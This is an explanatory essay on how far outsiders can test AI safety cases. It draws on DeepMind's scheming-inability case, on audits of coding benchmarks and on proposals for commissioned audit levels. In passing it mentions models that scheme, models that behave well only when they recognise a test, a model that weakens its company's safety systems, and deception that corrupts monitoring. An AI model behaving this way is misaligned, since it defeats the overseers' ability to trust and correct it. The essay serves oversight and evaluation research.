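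We also know about these cases because the critics published their findings. Nobody has counted the published safety arguments that outsiders ignored, or read without noticing a serious flaw, so the cases show that crowd review can find serious flaws, but not how often it does. Crowd review may also be too slow. Barrett and colleagues needed three months for one round of review of a single case, and volunteers working at that pace could easily finish after the model had been replaced.

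## Which parts of an AI safety case the public could test

The public can test only some parts of an AI safety case. A volunteer could find out in five minutes that DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't define "severe harm", and she could rerun one of its tests in an afternoon. But she could study the case for a year without learning how Google's staff monitored the model at work.

The table below gives a verdict on each part. Crowd review can settle a fault if an outsider could use public material to prove it to people who don't trust her. It can only raise a fault if she could give good reasons to think it exists but informed people might still disagree. It can't reach a part if she has no evidence about it. The verdicts apply only to faults, because failing to find one doesn't prove that a part is sound.

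| Part of the safety case | What the public needs | What a finding would look like | Who could confirm it | What crowd review could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and scope | The text | The case gives no threshold for "severe harm" | Any reader | Settle that a definition is missing, but only raise what it should be |
| Logical structure | The text, with its premises stated | The premises could all be true and the conclusion false | Anyone who can follow the argument | Settle |
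| Citations | The cited works | A cited work supports a weaker claim than the developer makes | Anyone who reads that work | Settle |
| Completeness of the threat model | A description of the system and its uses | A plausible route to harm that the developer left out | Specialists in that kind of harm | Raise |
| Evaluation tasks and scoring code | The tasks, the code and a model to run them on | A correct answer that the script marks wrong | Any competent programmer | Settle defects in the code, but only raise whether the tasks measure the right ability |
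| Statistics | Raw counts and the method | A margin of error that is too small for the number of trials | Anyone trained in statistics | Settle the arithmetic, but only raise the choice of method |
| Behaviour of the released model | Access to the version that the case covers | A prompt that often produces behaviour the developer ruled out | Anyone with access | Settle |
| Safeguards open to users | An account and permission to test | A method that gets past a filter | Other testers, preferably trusted ones | Settle |
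| Training and internal monitoring | Logs, training data and staff | A monitor that skipped some of the model's work | Employees, or reviewers with inside access | Not reach |
| Quality of elicitation (how hard testers tried to bring out an ability) | The model, the tasks and the testers' methods | A higher score from better tools or more attempts | Anyone who can pay for the computing | Settle that the effort was too small, but never that it was large enough |
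| Acceptability of the remaining risk | The estimated risk and who would bear it | An argument that the risk is too high | Nobody | Raise |

### Entries open to dispute

There is good evidence that the public can test a safety case's definitions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to a sentence they missed. The percentages are less certain, because the scoring involved subjective judgment.

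A developer can usually repair an invalid inference by adding a premise, so challenging a safety case on its logic is less secure than it looks. DeepMind's argument, for example, concerned harm through scheming, while its top claim covered all severe harm. The conclusion would follow if DeepMind added the premise that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only by scheming. A critic would then have to dispute that premise, and might only be able to raise doubts about it. The critic would do better if DeepMind narrowed its top claim instead.

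Outsiders can prove a threat model incomplete by describing one route to harm that it overlooks. But the developer can answer that the route is too improbable to matter, and critics can't dispute that without knowing how the company uses the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a route in which today's model weakens the company's safety systems, or staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. People outside Google can describe this route, but they can't find out how far Google's safety systems already depend on its models. Their suggestions could still be valuable, because Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

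Outsiders can partly test elicitation because they can try harder than the developer did. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that how capable AI agents appeared depended on how much computing power testers allowed them. An outsider who allows more and gets a much higher score has shown that the original test understated the model's capability. But outsiders usually have to use the public version of a model, which may refuse a dangerous task it could do, and they learn little about its capabilities when it refuses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers need versions without safety guardrails to find the upper limit of a system's risk.

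Outsiders can test a released model's behaviour if they have access to the version that the safety case covers. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a useful finding includes the exact prompt and how often it produced the behaviour, such as 14 times in 20. These tests may still miss the conditions that DeepMind's case covered, which was use inside the company, where staff may have given the model tools and permissions that no customer gets.

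A flaw in a safeguard is easy to prove but dangerous to publish. For example, anyone could confirm a method of getting past a filter on biological weapons by trying it, but people who want such weapons could use it too. A responsible finder therefore reports the method privately to a few trusted testers, and the public has to take their word that it works.

Outsiders can't see internal monitoring, but they could check the reasoning behind it. In September 2026, METR's *Notes* described work by Reilly Haskins and others, who listed the claims that would have to be true for a monitor to be effective. The monitor checks a model's individual actions and can block them. If a developer published a list like this, outsiders could look for missing claims, but they couldn't find out whether the listed claims were true inside the company.

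In judging whether a risk is acceptable, outsiders know as much as the developer about what matters to them, and they would bear much of the risk. They can also object to the standard a company uses. Stelling and colleagues noticed that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. But the people who volunteer to review a safety case don't represent everyone at risk, so even unanimous agreement among them wouldn't settle for the public whether the risk is acceptable.

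### Rerunning DeepMind's awareness tasks

DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness show what outsiders can do with released tasks. Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of tests for AI models, explains how to run them in *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*. A person needs access to a model and enough disk space, and *inspect-evals 0.30.0* recommends having about 100 GB free. Each task runs with one command. The software puts the model in a simulated workplace and usually checks whether the model changed the right configuration file or finished its job.

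Even a faithful rerun can give a different result if it allows fewer attempts. DeepMind gave a model 50 attempts at each task and counted the task as passed if one of them succeeded. Inspect Evals makes 10 attempts by default to save computing. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of passing with 50 attempts but only a 40 percent chance with 10. A failure reported by a volunteer who used the default may therefore not contradict DeepMind's result.

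Inspect Evals lists scores for three models from early 2025, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each passed 3 of the 11 tasks at the hard level. That is one more than DeepMind reported for the most capable models it tested, if DeepMind also counted the hard level. Inspect Evals gives only the totals, so readers can't see which task made the difference. At the easy level, the same models passed between 8 and 10 tasks, so whether a model is judged to have real awareness depends heavily on which level is used. None of the three was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of the safety case.

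A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to awareness. The simulated workplace imitates a deployment of Gemini, and Inspect Evals lists adapting it to other models as future work. In one task, the software censors the model's reasoning by default. Testers must turn this setting off for OpenAI's reasoning models, which send their reasoning in encrypted form and need it returned unchanged. Otherwise, testers might record a failure caused by the setting rather than the model.

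Outsiders can get such faults fixed. Inspect Evals accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved, but anyone can report a problem and attach logs that demonstrate it. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, each task has a version number that goes up when a change might make new scores incomparable with old ones. Readers can then tell whether two different scores came from the same test. Outsiders can also correct their own copies of the code without permission.

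Suppose she corrects a scoring script and finds that Gemini 2.5 Pro passes six tasks instead of two. She has then disproved DeepMind's claim about the score, and DeepMind might have to rely on its stealth results alone. If the model still passes only two, she has confirmed the claim. But Barrett and colleagues doubted whether the tasks measure the awareness a model would need to scheme inside the company, and correcting the script would not resolve that doubt.

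An outside researcher could write tests of awareness that are very different from DeepMind's. If the models that did well on DeepMind's tests also did well on the new ones, this would be some evidence that both sets measured a general ability. But a model might still act differently outside tests, when it had real work, months of memory and access to real systems.

For coding, researchers do have a standard outside the test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automated scores with the decisions of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source program. Maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the reference solutions written by people, so METR counted 68 percent as a full score. Even on this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. The tests could run as designed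 and still overstate how useful the models' code was. METR could measure this because maintainers routinely judge such code, but no comparable group routinely judges whether an AI model could get away with sabotage.

### How common defective tasks are

The same family of coding tests also shows how often the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the sound ones.

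In February 2026 OpenAI checked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent). The most common fault was that the tests required details that could not be inferred from the problem description. For one problem, a solution passed only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

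The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4 percent fault rate can't be applied to the whole set. But the 82 faulty problems found make up 16.4 percent of the full 500, so at least that share is faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent, which left little room to measure real progress.

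OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The next day an outsider published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, having used Anthropic's model Claude to help audit 100 random tasks. He most often found tests that were too lenient, but one test required a wrong answer, an error anyone can check without knowing who found it. A function was supposed to report whether a value was absent from a list. The number 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the function should return "true", but the test expected "false".

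Several audits of the two benchmarks followed within five months:

| Audit in 2026 | Who did it | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, February | OpenAI, with at least six engineers per problem | 138 difficult problems out of 500 | 59.4% had serious faults |
| SWE-bench Pro, February | One outsider, with Claude | 100 random tasks | Mostly tests that were too lenient |
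| SWE-bench Pro, May | Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark | A selection of models' attempts | Wrong verdicts on about a third |
| SWE-bench Pro, July | OpenAI, with AI agents and a researcher | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 | 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks) |
| SWE-bench Pro, July | OpenAI, with five engineers per task | The same 286 tasks | 249 broken tasks (34.1% of all tasks) |

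VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported Datacurve's result, which is less independent than the others because Datacurve was promoting its own test. But OpenAI reached a similar figure for tasks in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and the engineers did not review the other 445, so the true share could be higher.

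The agents and the engineers examined the same tasks but disagreed about 49 of them on balance. A test that expects "false" when the answer is "true" is clearly wrong, but it is harder to say whether a programmer could reasonably have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. So even in scoring code, outsiders can settle the clear faults, but other faults depend on judgment.

Outsiders noticed the problems in SWE-bench Pro months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, but there is no sign that their findings led to the withdrawal. A commenter on the LessWrong post said he had audited the whole benchmark and found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. He reported this to the maintainers and got no reply.

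Benchmark users can also act without waiting for the maintainers to fix a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The research group Epoch AI removed these records from its copy of SWE-bench Verified. It also excluded 16 problems, which could change a model's score by at most 3.2 points, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. The Center for AI Safety made its own repairs to the version it used and warned that official copies might still lack them, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

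If groups each repair a test separately, their scores are no longer comparable. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor suggests releasing small updates that fix only the known errors, so that people would need to rerun models only on the changed tasks. He audited another coding test, Terminal-Bench, and said it didn't take long.

Companies advertise their scores on these coding tests, so many people had a reason to look for faults. Tests of scheming attract less attention, and nobody seems to have published a similar audit of DeepMind's tasks. DeepMind wrote its tasks to test for scheming instead of collecting them from old projects, so they may be better than the coding tasks. But at least one in six problems in SWE-bench Verified was faulty even though three engineers had approved every problem.

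A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous if the developer is arguing that the model lacks an ability. Lenient tests make the model look more capable, so they would make that argument harder to support. An outsider with limited time should therefore start with the tasks that the model failed, as OpenAI did.

### What developers could publish, and at what cost

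Developers could let outsiders check more of a safety case by publishing their test tasks along with transcripts, which are full records of what the model did. Unlike a score, a transcript often shows whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused to try or had a broken tool. A company that doesn't want to publish all its transcripts could publish a random sample, preferably drawn by somebody else so that the company can't choose the flattering ones.

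The main drawback of releasing tasks is contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes a test or its answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the solution. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting name that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the program's release notes.

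Contamination usually raises scores, so it wouldn't make an argument from inability falsely reassuring. It is a bigger problem for an argument that a model behaves well, because the model might recognise the test and behave well only during it. Models may recognise even tests they haven't seen before. METR reported in its *Notes* in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, and that they often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a trap.

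OpenAI advises anyone who posts a test to protect it with a password, and advises developers to filter marked tests out of their training data. A developer could also release half its tasks and keep the other half private. If a model later did much better on the public half than on the private half, the developer would have reason to suspect contamination. But outsiders couldn't check the private half, so protecting the test this way would leave more of the evidence undisclosed.

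Publishing tasks and transcripts can also cause harm. A transcript of a model correctly answering questions about biological weapons would give readers those answers. Records of a model's reasoning could help rivals train their own models to imitate it, and records of staff work might contain trade secrets. Publishing everything makes sense for DeepMind's tasks, which use invented companies and people, but not for a test of weapons knowledge.

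Raw counts are much cheaper to publish. A developer that writes "the model never succeeded" might have tried 10 times or 1,000. With no successes in n attempts, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95 percent confidence level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or 26 percent for 10 attempts, 6 percent for 50 and 0.3 percent for 1,000. Outsiders could work this out for themselves if they had n. A count gives rivals little help, though counts from a small staff survey could reveal what particular employees answered.

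A developer could also make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. DeepMind limited its case to models released within four months, but it did not say what behaviour in that time would make the case invalid. Barrett and colleagues recommended that it do so, because situational awareness makes a product more useful and the developer will be working to increase it. DeepMind could have predicted, for example, that no successor in that period would pass more than four of its eleven awareness tasks. Outsiders with access to the successors could then have checked the prediction.

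Developers might predict only what they are sure of. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the prediction would come true 95 percent of the time when the model lacks the ability and 90 percent of the time when it has it, a success raises her estimate only to 51 percent. If the prediction would come true only 20 percent of the time when the model has the ability, a success raises her estimate to 83 percent. Bold predictions are more informative, but they harm the company more when they fail, and a company that fears a failed prediction might be tempted to test its next model less thoroughly.

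A developer's statement about its redactions can help outsiders check whether an argument holds without the hidden evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers say when further evidence exists and explain what role it plays. Such a statement takes little work to write, but a detailed one could reveal some of the redacted information.

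If a developer lists the known defeaters of its safety case, meaning reasons the argument might fail, critics don't have to rediscover them. The list is more useful if the developer also explains why it accepts each one. DeepMind listed several defeaters but neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so critics had no reasoning to examine. Publishing doubts about test design is harmless, but attackers could use a list of a safeguard's weaknesses as instructions. A company could also fill its list with weak objections to look candid, so outsiders would still need to search for others.

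Finally, a developer could prove which model produced an output. Without that proof, it could test one version and release another, and it could tell outsiders who found a problem that they had used the wrong version. The developer would publish a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the numbers that make it up, and attach to each answer a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The proof could be a statement of what was run, signed by special hardware, or a mathematical proof that reveals nothing else about the model. The Swiss voting servers used a similar mathematical proof to show that they had shuffled votes correctly.

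Mathematical proofs of this kind currently take far more computing than producing the answer, which makes them impractical to use for every conversation with a large model. Hardware statements take less computing but require trust in the chip maker. The Swiss case also shows that a proof can pass its check and still be false if the code behind it has a flaw. A rougher method is to give the tested and released models the same questions many times and compare how often each answer comes up. Outsiders could do this if the developer published reference answers, but they might miss a small change. Even a perfect proof would show only that the right model gave the answer, not that the answer was safe.

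Publishing raw counts, statements about redactions and explanations of defeaters has so few drawbacks that a developer would need a specific reason to leave them out. Developers need to decide separately for each test whether to publish its tasks and transcripts, because publishing a set of questions about viruses is much riskier than publishing a harmless office simulation.

### What commissioned review adds

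None of these measures would let the public inspect a company's training data or sit in on its safety decisions. For such parts, somebody has to examine confidential material on the public's behalf. Brundage and colleagues call this auditing and propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit should give:

| Level | Access and methods | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
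|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of testing through an interface, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to the model's internals, sample logs, unredacted safety cases and staff | Carelessness, and selective reporting of favourable results | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
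| 3, high | Years of work with full access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with secure logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

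Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they described the first level as the best current practice and thought the second would be feasible by mid-2026. They hoped the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommended the first level as a minimum for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 resembled the second level because it used internal data and staff interviews, but it covered only one question.

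The second level of auditing matters most for the parts the public can't check. At the first level, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, so they probably wouldn't notice if its monitoring worked differently from the description. At the second, they look at logs, ask staff how decisions are really made, and rerun some of the company's tests. They also check that the model they examined is the one in use.

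They still see only a sample. Suppose that a company ran 100 internal tests and misreported five, and that the auditors rerun ten at random. The chance that they pick none of the five is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.58

so they would probably miss all of the misreported tests. If they reran 45, the chance would fall to about 5 percent, at a much higher cost.

More access helps with some entries in the table more than others. Auditors can improve elicitation by removing a model's safeguards, and they can look for hazards in how the company actually uses it. But they can't learn from DeepMind whether its tasks measure the ability to scheme, because DeepMind doesn't know. They also can't decide how much risk the public should accept.

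The public also has to trust the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, and at the third level somebody other than the company under audit would have to pay. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits. This makes their description of what each level can't detect more persuasive, because it gives companies an argument against paying for the cheaper levels.

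Auditors could also make crowd review more useful by confirming that the public version of a model is the same as the one in the safety case. A volunteer's experiments would then count as evidence about that case. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions fail. Outsiders could check some of these conditions. If an audit applied only until the company gave its model long-term memory, for example, any customer who saw the new feature could point out that the audit had expired.
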